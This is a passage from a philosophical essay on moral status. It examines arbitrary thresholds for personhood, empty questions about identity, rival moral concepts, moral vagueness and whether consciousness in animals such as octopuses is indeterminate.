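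That question sometimes has an answer. A mule is usually sterile, but it can be healthy or sick, and starvation is bad for it. If living things matter because they have a good of their own, the mule is a reason to drop reproduction from the list. This version of the objection is close to the complaint that someone has chosen the wrong property, although Floris and Timmer insist it is different.

Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, agrees that thresholds of mental ability are arbitrary, and tentatively bases equality on the capacity for conscious experience, which he thinks a being either has or lacks. Consciousness might appear all at once when certain parts of a brain begin working together. This is much harder to believe of autonomy, which involves several abilities that children acquire slowly. But Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Borderline consciousness* that consciousness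 has borderline cases too. Ebert's proposal also seems to make a conscious mouse the equal of a human, which few people seeking a basis for human equality want.

### Any amount is enough

Shelly Kagan objects to any sharp cut-off. In a 2019 book, Kagan proposed that a being with any autonomy has some rights, and that its rights get stronger as its autonomy increases. Nobody then has to explain why one level of autonomy is enough for rights and a slightly lower level is not.

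Floris and Timmer reply that autonomy must also begin somewhere. A being needs some ability to take in, understand and remember information before it can choose anything, and no theory of autonomy specifies how much. This is true, but if a being with almost no autonomy has almost no status, it hardly matters exactly where autonomy begins. Floris and Timmer's own theory has a similar starting point, and they say that the change in status there should be moderate.

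Their more serious reply is that if rights get stronger with autonomy, an unusually thoughtful adult has stronger rights than an ordinary one, and if they don't, any autonomy at all gives a being the same status as everyone else. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a creature that makes only three decisions in its life, each a decade apart, and each time decides to have lunch now. Few people would call this creature their equal, though it has some autonomy.

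Kagan sees the problem and offers a solution. In the essay *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he suggests judging moral rules by how well people with ordinary knowledge and motivation could follow them, an approach he calls practical realism. People would make too many mistakes if they had to place each being on a fine scale, so the best rules might recognise only about half a dozen levels. As a rough illustration, Kagan suggests these:

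1. persons;
2. the animals closest to being persons, such as dolphins, great apes and squid;
3. dogs, pigs and parrots;
4. rabbits, cows and squirrels;
5. fish, reptiles and most birds;
6. insects and spiders.

People would normally assign an animal to a level by its species, because testing each animal would be impractical. They could make exceptions for obvious cases, such as a golden retriever that can write poetry after taking a supervitamin. Kagan thinks that, with so few levels, ordinary adult humans would very likely all belong to the same one and so have equal status.

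Practical realism explains well why a rule might use broad categories. But each category has a boundary, and Floris and Timmer point out that the arbitrariness objection applies to all of them. Practical realism also makes human equality depend partly on how bad we are at measuring one another. Kagan doubts that people could ever manage enough levels to divide ordinary adults, but someone who believes in equality probably thinks it would still hold if someone invented a perfect test.

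### A status in between

In a 2002 book, McMahan suggested giving an intermediate status to beings for which it would be arbitrary to say that they have full status or that they lack it. This replaces one cut-off with two. If a being at 4 has status 4, a being at 6 has status 10, and everything between them has status 7, there are two jumps of 3 instead of one of 6. Each jump still needs a justification, and Ebert concludes that the proposal doesn't solve the problem.

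McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, improves on it by letting status rise within the intermediate range. Below a lower threshold, we may trade off beings' interests based only on how strong those interests are. Above a higher threshold, all beings are equals, and nobody may kill one to benefit others except to prevent a vastly greater harm to other equals. Between the thresholds, protection gets stronger as psychological capacity increases, until a being just below the higher threshold has "almost maximum inviolability". A growing child's status therefore never changes radically all at once.

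Using the earlier numbers, status now climbs by 3 for each degree between 4 and 6. A being at 5 has status 7, and a being at 5.9 has 9.7, very close to the 10 it would have at 6. Moving either threshold slightly would change any being's status only slightly. This is the best of the attempts to keep a high status for persons, but the climb is still steep, and McMahan gives no reason why it should happen between 4 and 6.

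McMahan also worries about whether someone may sacrifice a person just above the higher threshold to save many beings just below it. If they may, the threshold protects persons less than it was supposed to, but if they may not, a tiny difference in capacity outweighs any number of lives. A theory with no thresholds would avoid this problem, but it would give people with greater mental capacities more protection than others, which McMahan finds "profoundly counterintuitive".

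### How much should depend on the line?

Since none of these solutions fully works, Floris and Timmer accept that thresholds are arbitrary and try to limit how much this matters. On their moderate discontinuity view, beings just above and just below the threshold should differ only moderately in status. If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, the difference should come mainly from their distance from the threshold.

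Floris and Timmer give an example with a threshold of 5. A dolphin has the relevant property to degree 4, and a three-year-old has it to degree 6. On what they call the strong view, the dolphin has status 4 and the child has status 10, so the child's interests count two and a half times as much as the dolphin's comparable interests. The table adds a mouse, an adult and three moderate alternatives. The numbers in the moderate columns are only examples of the patterns that Floris and Timmer describe.

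| Being | Degree of the property | Strong jump, then level | Moderate jump, then level | No jump, then level | Moderate jump, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Three-year-old | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Adult | 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 11 |

With a moderate jump, the child's interests count 1.75 times as much as the dolphin's, and with no jump they count 1.25 times as much. The size of the jump can change what people ought to do. Suppose a rescuer can spare either one child or two dolphins the same amount of pain each, and that we may multiply pain by status and add up the results. The rescuer should then help the child on the strong view, where the totals are 10 for the child and 8 for the dolphins, but should help the dolphins if the jump is moderate, because the child's total falls to 7.

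Someone who thinks in terms of rights would not add up pains like this. Floris and Timmer choose milder examples. They say entertainment or a modest medical improvement cannot justify harming dolphins or apes, and protecting the habitats of such animals can matter more than expanding farms or tourism.

The pattern without a jump resembles a view several philosophers have considered. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* mentions DeGrazia's suggestion that status might rise steadily and level off where personhood begins. *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status* (Lovering 2004) describes a similar principle as common in the debate.

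### Equality or superiority

Most people believe both that all persons are equals and that persons have a much higher status than animals. Floris and Timmer argue that these beliefs are incompatible:

1. The exact position of the threshold for being a person is arbitrary.
2. So beings just above it should have only a moderately higher status than beings just below it.
3. Young children are just above it, and dolphins are just below it.
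4. So young children have only a moderately higher status than dolphins.
5. All persons, including young children, have equal status.
6. So adults have only a moderately higher status than dolphins.

In the table's last column, an adult's interests count 2.75 times as much as a dolphin's, but they also count more than a child's. In the two columns before it, the adult and the child are equals, but their interests don't count for much more than the dolphin's. Since hardly anyone will give up equality, Floris and Timmer conclude that we should instead give up the great superiority of persons over animals.

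The argument concerns only animals near the threshold, so it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. With a moderate jump, an adult still has seven times the status of a mouse, so someone could accept every step and continue to think that persons are far superior to mice, hens and fish.

The third step is also open to doubt. Christiano believes there is a real gap between persons and other animals. Higher mammals anticipate the future and follow something like social norms, but persons can also ask whether their norms are good and change them. If the most capable animal were at degree 2 and the least capable person at 6, it would make no practical difference whether the line was at 3 or 5, because no being would be in between.

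As children develop, their capacities pass through the range between those of animals and those of adult humans. McMahan points out that a threshold high enough to exclude all animals would therefore exclude young children too. Christiano accepts that some humans lack the capacities of persons and so don't have the same status.

Newborns are a problem for everyone who uses a single scale. A newborn can do far less than a dolphin, so it would probably score below 4 on this scale. Anyone who insists that newborns are our equals must base newborns' status on something else, such as potential. But that basis might also separate humans from dolphins, and then the third step would no longer lead to the conclusion. The dilemma is therefore hardest to escape for those who, like many followers of Kant, derive both equality and superiority from one capacity that comes in degrees.

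If the line's position has no justification, a moderate jump there, from just under 5 to 7, has none either. It is merely smaller than a jump to 10. Floris and Timmer do allow a version with no jump, but in that version status stops rising at 5, and someone can ask why it doesn't stop at 6. If they consistently shrank every difference that depends on an arbitrary point, they would end up with a smooth slope, and persons would have unequal status. To avoid that, they need a reason for equality above the line that doesn't come from the arbitrariness objection. Carter's account of respect might provide one.

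### Voting ages and moral status

Laws often set sharp cut-offs for things that change gradually. Where the voting age is 18, a citizen has no vote the day before turning 18 and a full vote the next day, although one day makes no difference to anyone's judgement. Nobody proposes giving 17-year-olds a fraction of a vote instead.

There are good reasons to set a fixed voting age, even though there is no good reason to prefer one exact age over another close to it. Officials can check a date of birth in seconds, and they have little room to favour their own side. Testing each voter's political competence would take longer and invite abuse, as literacy tests did when American states used them to keep Black citizens from voting. It also makes sense to choose an age from the range in which most people become able to vote sensibly. Once that narrows the choice to a few ages, a legislature can pick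 any of them.

Floris and Timmer reject using convention to set the threshold for moral status in this way. They say that conventions depend on arbitrary decisions, and that a society could use them to defend prejudice against disabled people, the old or the young, or other species. The history of slavery shows that this danger is real, but it arises mainly when convention determines the whole range of possible lines. If moral reasons already rule out every line that excludes a race or all disabled people, a society has much less room for prejudice in choosing among the rest.

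Carter goes further and holds that a person's moral or political status *should* be a social construction based on the range property. This is plausible for political status, such as the right to vote, but less so for moral status. If a society moved the threshold from 5 to 6, its courts would treat harm to a being at 5.5 differently, but hurting that being would not become acceptable.

A legislature can set an exact cut-off without claiming that moral status begins there, and moral status may have no exact beginning. The law needs an exact line because a prosecutor must know whether to bring charges. A voting age of 18 doesn't imply that every 17-year-old has poor judgement, and a law that protects animals above some level of sentience need not imply that animals just below it don't matter.

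A 17-year-old who misses an election can vote in the next one, but an animal excluded by law remains excluded and may die as a result. A voting age is easy to accept partly because nearly everyone is below it for a time and above it later, and those it excludes lose little. A legislature deciding who has the right not to be killed therefore needs a narrower range of possible cut-offs, and better evidence, than one setting a voting age.

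### Options for someone who must draw a line

Suppose a legislator has to decide which animals researchers may use in painful or lethal experiments, and has already chosen sentience as the criterion. She has several options, some of which she can combine:

- She can look for a gap. If no animal that laboratories use falls between two degrees of sentience, any line between them has the same effect. This works until someone discovers or creates an animal in the gap.
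- She can replace the line with a slope, so that an experiment on a more sentient animal needs a larger expected benefit. This suits decisions about how much pain to allow. It is less help with killing, because a committee must eventually permit the experiment or forbid it.
- She can keep the line but make less depend on it. Animals just below it might still get pain relief, decent housing and an ethics review, and lose only the protection from being killed.
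- She can let reasons fix a range and choose a point within it by convention. If wrongly excluding an animal would be worse than wrongly including one, caution favours the more inclusive end. The law should state the reasons for the range and require a review when the evidence changes.
- She can put the line low enough to include every being she is certain about, and accept whatever else comes with them. If the same line has to protect all newborns because they can feel pain, it will protect rats as well, and most of the experiments will have to stop.

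## Whether the choice between criteria is arbitrary

The legislator drawing a line for animal experiments had already chosen sentience as her criterion. If she had chosen autonomy instead, most laboratory animals would have no protection, wherever she drew the line. Moving a cut-off slightly affects only the beings near it, but changing the criterion can affect billions. An arbitrary choice of criterion would therefore matter even more than an arbitrary cut-off.

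### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call such a choice arbitrary may mean any of these things:

- **No reason favours this option over its near rivals.** This is the complaint about exact thresholds, since nothing about autonomy explains why the cut-off should be at 5 and not at 6.
- **No fact independent of us settles the matter.** Astronomers could all be wrong about how many moons Jupiter has, but chess players could not all be wrong about how a bishop moves.
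- **The reasons depend on purposes we could have lacked.** Which boat is best, for instance, depends on what it is for.
- **The choice is a convention whose value lies in being shared.** It hardly matters which side of the road a country drives on, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

Calling a choice arbitrary is clearly a criticism only if it means that the choice was made without a reason. British drivers have an excellent reason to keep left, even though left is the correct side only because people adopted that rule. A doctor's reasons for prescribing an antibiotic depend on the patient's wish to get well, but that doesn't make the prescription arbitrary. So even if a criterion for moral patients depends on human purposes, it doesn't follow that any other criterion would be just as good. "Weighs more than a kilogram" would plainly be a worse criterion than sentience, because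 weight alone doesn't give a being anything to lose.

Other rivals are harder to rule out. Suppose someone says persons matter because they can think, feel and care. Register (2023) replies in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons* that a human brain can apparently do this too, as can the top half of a human. So can a "personite", which is a stretch of a person's existence treated as a thing in its own right, such as a woman from her fortieth birthday onwards. If a court makes the woman pay for an accident she caused at thirty-nine, the personite pays for something that happened before it existed. Hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the personite. But it has the same mental capacities as the woman, so those capacities can't fully explain why she matters and it doesn't.

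Register proposes being the object of a pattern of self-concern as a feature that only the person has. When the woman stubs her toe, she feels the pain as something bad happening to herself, and the self she cares about has toes and a childhood, unlike her brain or the personite. Philosophers who deny that personites exist, or that brains think, don't need this solution. Still, the example shows that a criterion can look well supported until someone thinks of a rival criterion that the same reason supports.

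### Parfit's empty questions

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought some questions about persons have no answer, and that we can know everything that happens without answering them. In *A Response*, he describes a range of imaginary operations called the Physical Spectrum. In each one, surgeons replace some of his cells with exact duplicates, so the person who wakes up is always just like him.

1. If they replace 1% of the cells, the person who wakes up is clearly Parfit.
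2. If they replace all of them, the result is the same as teletransportation, the case that divided Braddon-Mitchell's students. Parfit expects most people to say that the person who wakes up is someone else.
3. If they replace half, it is natural to ask whether the person who wakes up is Parfit or only someone exactly like him.

Parfit calls the last question empty because its two possible answers describe the same course of events. Anyone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced knows everything about what happened. He compares it to a question about a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few people start a club with the same name and rules. We could ask whether it is the same club or a new one just like it, but few people would think there was a hidden fact to discover.

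This follows from what Parfit calls reductionism, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections. According to Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, the question would have a definite answer in every case only if each of us were something like an indivisible soul, and there are no such things. Pollock (2022), in *Death by Redescription*, objects that Parfit never explained how emptiness is related to vagueness. Pollock argues that explaining this leads to the more radical conclusion that whether a person persists is always an empty question. If so, a question can be empty even in a case that nobody finds difficult.

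Some questions about who is a person may be empty too. Suppose primatologists knew everything about how a chimpanzee thinks and feels. If they still disagreed about whether it was a person in Locke's descriptive sense, they would probably be disagreeing only about how to describe it.

### When treatment depends on the description

The idea of an empty question is harder to accept when something important depends on the answer. A patient about to have half his cells replaced wants to know whether he will wake up. If the person who wakes up will be in pain, it seems that either the patient will feel that pain or he won't. Parfit admits that his own belief in a deeper fact is hard to give up and returns whenever he forgets the arguments.

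Punishment raises the same difficulty. In another of Parfit's cases, he has committed a serious crime, and a scanner makes a replica of him without destroying him. The police catch the replica, called Backup, and a judge gives him a life sentence because he has Parfit's character and apparent memories. Backup protests that he did not choose to resemble Parfit and cannot deserve punishment for a crime committed before he existed.

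Most people would side with Backup. But if reductionism is true, Backup fails to be Parfit only because his memories and character came from a scanner rather than from the continued existence of Parfit's brain. Most people would say he is innocent because a deeper fact is missing, not because of this unusual cause. On Parfit's view, that fact is missing in ordinary criminals too. Parfit concludes that if people could deserve punishment only because of such a fact, nobody ever deserves it.

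A reductionist could avoid that conclusion by arguing that the cause does matter, or that Backup is guilty. Either argument has to be about the connections between Parfit and Backup. If the judge thought that "Backup is Parfit" and "Backup is only like Parfit" were equally good descriptions of the same facts, he could not justify a life sentence by choosing the first, because choosing the second would have set Backup free.

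The choice of whether to call a patient a "person" may be arbitrary, but what happens to her must not depend on it. Suppose a hospital knows everything about an unconscious patient and decides that the question of whether she is a person is empty. It may not then stop her treatment on the grounds that it has chosen to answer no. It needs a reason such as her inability to feel anything, her earlier wishes or what further treatment would do to her.

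### Choices made for a purpose

Even if the facts permit several descriptions, there can be good reasons to prefer one. Thomasson develops this idea in her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, in reply to the worry that our choice of concepts will be arbitrary unless the world itself has divisions for them to match. Theodore Sider, for example, finds it very hard to believe that electrons belong together in a way that electrons and cows do not only because of something about us.

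Thomasson replies with the example of her child, who has a nut allergy that could kill within minutes. People use the word "nut" for peanuts, coconuts, nutmeg and doughnuts, none of which is a tree nut. Unlike the everyday concept, a biological concept of nuts can be used to predict which foods are dangerous. It is therefore objectively better for anyone who wants to keep the child alive, and ordinary empirical evidence shows this.

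"Person" has a different purpose, which is mainly to assign rights and responsibilities, but critics can still ask how well a concept serves it. Thomasson describes several ways to fail:

- **Nothing could do the job.** Astronomers introduced "Vulcan" as the name of a planet that would explain Mercury's orbit, and dropped it when they found that there was no such planet.
- **The concept does a different job from the one its users claim.** People presented racial categories as scientific, but the categories mostly gave false authority to oppression.
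- **The concept works only for a privileged few.** The idea of "received" English, for instance, has reinforced class prejudice.

Thomasson also allows for ties, just as two bridge designs can be equally good. A town can toss a coin to choose between them. A tie between two criteria for moral patients is more troubling, because some beings may qualify under only one of them, and a coin toss would then decide whether anyone has to consider their suffering.

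But all these criticisms depend on purposes, and the chapter sets aside what justifies those purposes. It says only which concepts people should use given their goals. That is enough for a word like "nut", since nearly everyone wants to avoid a fatal allergic reaction. But the two sides in the abortion debate want different things from the word "person", and each could design a concept that served its purpose perfectly.

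Thomasson therefore shows that people can have reasons for choosing one concept over another, but not that everyone has the same reasons. It isn't a strong objection in itself that a purpose is optional, since medicine depends on the optional purpose of staying healthy. The objection is stronger when some people choose the purpose and others are harmed by it, as with the slaveholders' concept of a person. Queloz's requirement that the purpose should survive careful reflection helps with hypocrites and the badly informed, but less with a consistent slaveholder who has reflected and doesn't mind the harm.

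### Rival concepts of "ought"

Matti Eklund argues, in another chapter of Burgess and colleagues' volume, that even the question of which purposes people ought to have may have rival versions. Two invented communities, the Northerners and the Southerners, illustrate his argument. They speak almost the same language, and both use the word "ought" to decide what to do and to criticise one another. However, the Northerners' word applies to whatever best respects the interests of all sentient beings, while the Southerners' word, written here as "ought*", applies to whatever best respects the interests of all rational agents.

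Both communities are considering a painful experiment on hens that would produce a slightly better cough medicine. They ought not to do it, and they ought* to do it. Once the communities understand each other's words, they can agree that both statements are true, but they still have to decide whether to do the experiment.

The question of which word they should follow has a trivial answer on either meaning of "should". If "should" has the Northern meaning, they ought to do what they ought to do. If it has the Southern meaning, they ought* to do what they ought* to do. Replacing "should" with a scientific term doesn't help, because someone could know which word is more useful in a theory and still not know what to do with the hens.

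Eklund presents this as a dilemma. Either there is a further question about which concept to follow, but nobody can state it, or there is no further question, and nothing favours doing what is right over doing what is right*, even if what is right* includes things we find abhorrent. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) asks what follows if I know that I ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, and I can't do both.

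Whether such communities are possible depends on how moral words get their meaning, and Eklund doesn't claim that they are. If a word refers to whatever has regularly caused people to use it, as many philosophers think "water" does, then two communities could easily use "ought" for different things. But if the word's role in deciding and criticising is enough to fix what it refers to, both communities would be talking about the same thing, and at least one would be wrong about the hens. Eklund points out that someone could still introduce a word with a slightly different role, which would raise the problem again. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, thinks that the theory that a word's role fixes its reference does nothing to secure the ambitious kind of realism Eklund has in mind, and that such realists can answer the challenge without it.

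The problem is serious for moral philosophy, but it is a weak reason to call the choice between sentience and autonomy arbitrary, because it applies equally to the judgement that torture is wrong. People who disagree about persons also don't behave much like Northerners and Southerners. They contradict each other, offer reasons they expect the other side to recognise, and occasionally change their minds. This suggests that they share a concept of what they ought to do and disagree about what it applies to.

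### Whether the world itself is vague

Moral realists believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or how anyone speaks. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that if a strong form of realism is true and morality has borderline cases, those cases are part of the world and would remain even if we spoke a perfect language and knew everything. So the moral facts may leave it unsettled whether some beings are persons, even though realists might hope for an exact answer that nobody has discovered yet.

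Schoenfield's argument begins with an apple called Kidd's Orange Red, a borderline case of "red". Nobody worries about whether it is red, because the answer depends at most on how people use the word. People do worry about moral borderline cases. In her example, Cheryl is 150 days pregnant, and she and her partner would have to miss a holiday with friends if she had the baby. Schoenfield assumes that an abortion for this reason would be permissible after one day and wrong after nine months, so the couple agonise over whether it is permissible now.

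A linguistic anthropologist then brings them folders of data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They analyse the data all night, and by morning they have established that every definition consistent with local usage permits the abortion. They conclude, with relief, that it is permissible. This is a ridiculous way to settle a moral question, and Schoenfield uses it to reject the usual explanations of vagueness:

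1. Suppose that "permissible" is vague in the way "red" is, so that small changes in usage change what it refers to. The folders could then settle Cheryl's question, which is absurd.
2. Suppose instead that small changes in usage make no difference to what the word refers to. People could not then remove the borderline cases by speaking more precisely, so a perfect language would have them too.
3. Suppose that there is an exact but unknowable line. The best-known explanation of why nobody can know it is that usage could easily have been slightly different, and the line would then have been elsewhere. This again makes morality depend on usage.
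4. So the vagueness is in the world.

The argument by elimination depends on rejecting all three of the other options, and other philosophers have defended each of them. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that a realist can treat moral vagueness as purely linguistic if a moral term's role in reasoning fixes what it refers to. Wen offers a theory in which the reference of moral words shifts with usage, and it is meant to be compatible with at least a minimal realism. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* defends the view that moral terms have exact but unknowable boundaries. Schoenfield also accepts that someone who can't believe the world itself is vague might instead give up realism or deny that morality has borderline cases.

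In a blog post, the philosopher Pruss takes the last option, at least for any vagueness that isn't just ignorance. He thinks that moral obligation overrides everything else. Only one precisification of "obligation" could do that, so the word can have only one admissible precisification. Whether something is a person therefore can't be vague, because then it would be vague whether we are obliged to respect it. Pruss sees that the argument also applies to words like "bald". If a man with a little hair has promised to become bald, he is obliged to remove some of it only if he is not bald already. Pruss is willing to accept that all vagueness is ignorance. Most people will find it easier to believe that obligations can be vague.

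### Constantinescu's dilemma

In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu argues that non-naturalist moral realists can't accept either vague or exact moral properties. They hold that moral properties are objective, give us reasons to act, and depend on natural facts without being reducible to them. Constantinescu gives the example of Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family. A patient rings in a crisis. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend an hour with the patient and clearly impermissible to spend eight, but two hours is a borderline case.

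If permissibility itself is vague, non-naturalists must explain how. Perhaps people's conventions decide the borderline cases, but then morality isn't fully objective. Or perhaps permissibility covers a blurred range of exact properties, as "blue" covers many shades. Permissibility then begins to look reducible to those properties, unless they are moral too.

If permissibility has an exact limit, at some point a single extra nanosecond makes Abe's absence wrong. Constantinescu imagines Mia, who has perfect moral judgement and knows when a white lie becomes a guilty one and when a fetus becomes a person. Mia would praise Abe for leaving one nanosecond before the limit and blame him for leaving one nanosecond after it. Constantinescu objects that a tiny natural difference can't make a large moral difference, and that a limit nobody could discover gives Abe no usable reason to go home.

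The objection to exact limits is weaker than it looks. Small causes sometimes have large effects, as when a slight fall in temperature makes a lake safe to skate on, so anyone who thinks morality is different needs to say why. Crossing an exact limit also need not make a large moral difference. Perhaps leaving a nanosecond late is wrong, but so slightly that it would be unreasonable for Mia to complain.

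The idea that conventions decide borderline cases also deserves more credit than non-naturalists can give it. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who proposed it, thinks that independent facts determine the clear cases of a vague word and that speakers' judgements decide only the cases those facts leave open. A healthy adult would then be a person whatever anyone decides, while a community would have some freedom in classifying a truly borderline being. Voting ages already work in much the same way. But a community can't gain this freedom just by declaring a case borderline, since slaveholders could have declared the people they enslaved borderline cases.

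### Two sisters and an ultrasound

People could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether something is a "person". Suppose the two sisters described earlier, who respond differently to the same ultrasound picture, agree about what the fetus can feel, what it will become, how an abortion would affect everyone involved, and how English speakers use the word "person". One still says the fetus is a person in the moral sense, and the other denies it.

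A **realist** will say that at least one sister is mistaken. If the fetus is a borderline case, both are mistaken, because each gives a definite answer where there isn't one. Constantinescu quotes Parfit's suggestion that people might often stop disagreeing about whether an act is wrong if they stopped assuming that there must be an answer. That may be true of some disputes, but it doesn't help a woman who is certain that the fetus is a person. The realist's main difficulty is explaining how either sister could discover her mistake, since they have no more facts to check. They can still test each other's principles on other cases, such as newborns and unconscious patients. This may reveal an inconsistency, but if both sisters are consistent, they could still disagree.

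An **expressivist** thinks that moral statements mainly express attitudes. On this view, the first sister is expressing a commitment to protecting the fetus, and the second is rejecting that commitment. They disagree the way two people do when one plans to sell the family house and the other plans to keep it. Neither has to be wrong about any fact, but they can't both get their way. An expressivist can also explain borderline cases. Constantinescu suggests that these are cases where ambivalence is the right attitude because there are strong considerations on both sides.

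It doesn't follow that every choice is acceptable. Saying that it doesn't matter how people treat a fetus would express indifference, which both sisters might reject. Each can also admit that she could be mistaken, meaning that she might change her attitude if she thought more clearly. The expressivist has less to say to someone who thinks clearly and still has a repugnant attitude. We can sincerely condemn a consistent slaveholder, but on this view our condemnation expresses our attitudes rather than reporting a fact he has missed.

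According to a **relativist**, each sister's statement is true or false only by some standard, such as that of her church or community. If their standards differ, both statements may be true. But then they no longer contradict each other, just as "it's raining here" in Glasgow doesn't contradict "it's dry here" in Cairo. Schoenfield mentions a similar worry about communities that use "permissible" slightly differently. They only seem to disagree, because they mean different things by the word. A relativist can reply that the sisters still want incompatible laws. They do, but each also thinks the other is wrong, and on the relativist's account neither is. Relativism also can't easily explain what slaveholders got wrong, a problem it shares with the view that communities confer status.

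All three can agree that there are reasons for and against each sister's criterion. They disagree about whether an independent fact could make one of the sisters right, and none has a method guaranteed to get the sisters to agree. The sisters live in the same country and need a single law on abortion. The second sister may accept a time limit a few weeks earlier than she would have chosen, because a settled rule is useful to everyone. The first can't see the rule as a convention like driving on the left, because she believes it allows people to be killed.

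## Deciding which minds count

If a country adopts sentience as its criterion for moral patients, the only remaining task seems to be for scientists to find out which beings can feel. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) describes the kind of evidence they can collect. The biologist Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid, and they groomed the injured spot unless a local anaesthetic numbed it. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and to prefer the one where they had received the anaesthetic.

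The octopuses clearly treated the injury as something bad. Whether it also felt bad to them, or felt like anything, is a separate question. Most people assume this question has an answer, even if nobody ever finds it. Several philosophers think it may have none, and that even a complete account of the octopus's brain would not provide one.

Here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Sentience requires consciousness, so if there is no fact about whether an octopus is conscious, there may be no fact about whether it meets the country's criterion.

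### Whether consciousness has borderline cases

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, argues that there are only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or some beings are borderline cases. Few people can believe either of the first two. A sharp line is also hard to believe in, because brains evolved gradually. For example, Birch mentions a hypothesis that consciousness is a pattern of activity that depends on neurons in a particular layer of the neocortex. The neocortex acquired its layers in tiny steps, so some of our distant ancestors probably had brains that were borderline cases of having layers at all. If the hypothesis is right, those animals were also borderline cases of being conscious.

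The usual objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that nobody can imagine one. Anyone who tries ends up imagining a dim or confused experience, which is still an experience. Schwitzgebel replies in a blog post, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), that this test is unfair because it requires us to imagine what a state is like when that state isn't clearly like anything. Nobody can imagine what dreamless sleep is like either, but dreamless sleep still occurs.

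Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, has a more careful argument for a sharp line. He compares consciousness to a light, which may be bright or dim but is on if it gives any light at all. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every borderline case of a word has some description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. A man who is five foot ten is a borderline case of "tall", for instance, and his height explains why.
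2. We can conceive of zombies, meaning beings that are physically just like conscious ones but have no experiences.
3. So a description of a creature's brain and behaviour can't show that it is a borderline case of "conscious", because a speaker can always conceive that the creature is a zombie, which is clearly not conscious.
4. A description that mentions any experience, however faint, is of a creature that clearly is conscious.
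5. So no description would do, and "conscious" has no borderline cases.

A materialist, who thinks that the mind is entirely physical, can reject the first step. If consciousness is a physical property whose nature we can't discover just by thinking about our experiences, we may not be able to discover where it ends that way either. Simon also uses "borderline case" only for cases that competent speakers could in principle recognise. He allows that a word might fail to settle a case in a way its speakers could never detect, so his argument doesn't show that every creature is either definitely conscious or definitely not.

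A sharp line around consciousness would also not give a country a sharp line around sentience. Simon accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. A simple animal might definitely have experiences, yet it could be vague whether any of them are unpleasant.

Birch calls vagueness of this kind mild, because it should affect few species. All living mammals definitely have a neocortex, for instance, and the ancestors that were borderline cases are extinct. But if consciousness develops gradually, every human passes through a borderline stage before or after birth, and a law on late abortion has to account for that.

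### Two properties with an equal claim

Birch's main worry is a kind of indeterminacy that would affect most of the animal kingdom. It arises under type-B materialism, a popular form of materialism which holds that consciousness is a physical property but that the concept of consciousness doesn't tell us which one. People form the concept by attending to their own experiences and thinking, in effect, "states of this sort".

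A human experience belongs to more than one sort. Suppose scientists agree that people are conscious of something when their brains broadcast it to many systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Birch calls a functional property like this F, and he calls the arrangement of neurons that does the broadcasting in humans N. Every conscious human state has both properties, so we can't tell from our own experience whether "states of this sort" means states with F or states with N.

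Some other animals may have F without N. N seems to depend on the neocortex, which only mammals have, but birds, fish and octopuses may have evolved F with different neurons. An octopus would then definitely have F and definitely lack N. It would be like Jones, who has all of one capacity and none of another when nobody has settled which of them a responsible person needs. The ancestors with half-formed layers were a different kind of case, because they were halfway along a scale.

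For most words, something else would settle what the word refers to. A patient who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh still means arthritis by the word, because he defers to doctors. But there are no experts on what I mean by "this" when I attend to a headache. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests looking at the predictions the concept helps us make. If I consciously see a face, for example, I will probably remember it later, so perhaps "conscious" refers to whatever explains why such predictions succeed. Birch replies that F and N explain this success equally well, one in terms of what the brain does and the other in terms of the neurons that do it. Predictions about octopuses might distinguish F from N, but we could count them as successful only if we had already decided that octopuses are conscious.

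Birch then draws the moral conclusion:

1. If a being consciously experiences its interests being met or thwarted, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious.
2. Many animals that aren't mammals respond to things as good or bad for them, so whether they qualify depends on whether those responses are conscious.
3. "Conscious" is indeterminate between N, which these animals lack, and F, which many of them have.
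4. So for many of these animals it is indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

The argument doesn't apply to dualists, because they can say that "conscious" refers to something beyond the physical. Birch considers it wishful thinking to reject type-B materialism only because its consequences are unwelcome. The third premise is the most doubtful, since it depends on scientists finding two properties that coincide in every conscious human state. If a brain injury or implant ever left a patient with F but not N, we could ask her what she experienced. But she would need F to answer, so her report might not settle much.

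### Carruthers's view

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether any nonhuman animal is conscious. In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he compares the question to one about house-hunting. Someone moving to a new city walks down a street and says, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live." She couldn't list what she likes about it. Whether another neighbourhood is also of that sort depends on what she would say if she saw it.

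By the same reasoning, a monkey has states "of this sort" if I would recognise them in the way I recognise my own experiences. Testing this would require giving the monkey my ability to recognise experiences. But a monkey that could reflect on its own mental states as I do would no longer have a monkey's mind. We therefore learn nothing from the test about the monkey as it is, and Carruthers thinks that nothing else could make the answer true or false. He says the same of human infants.

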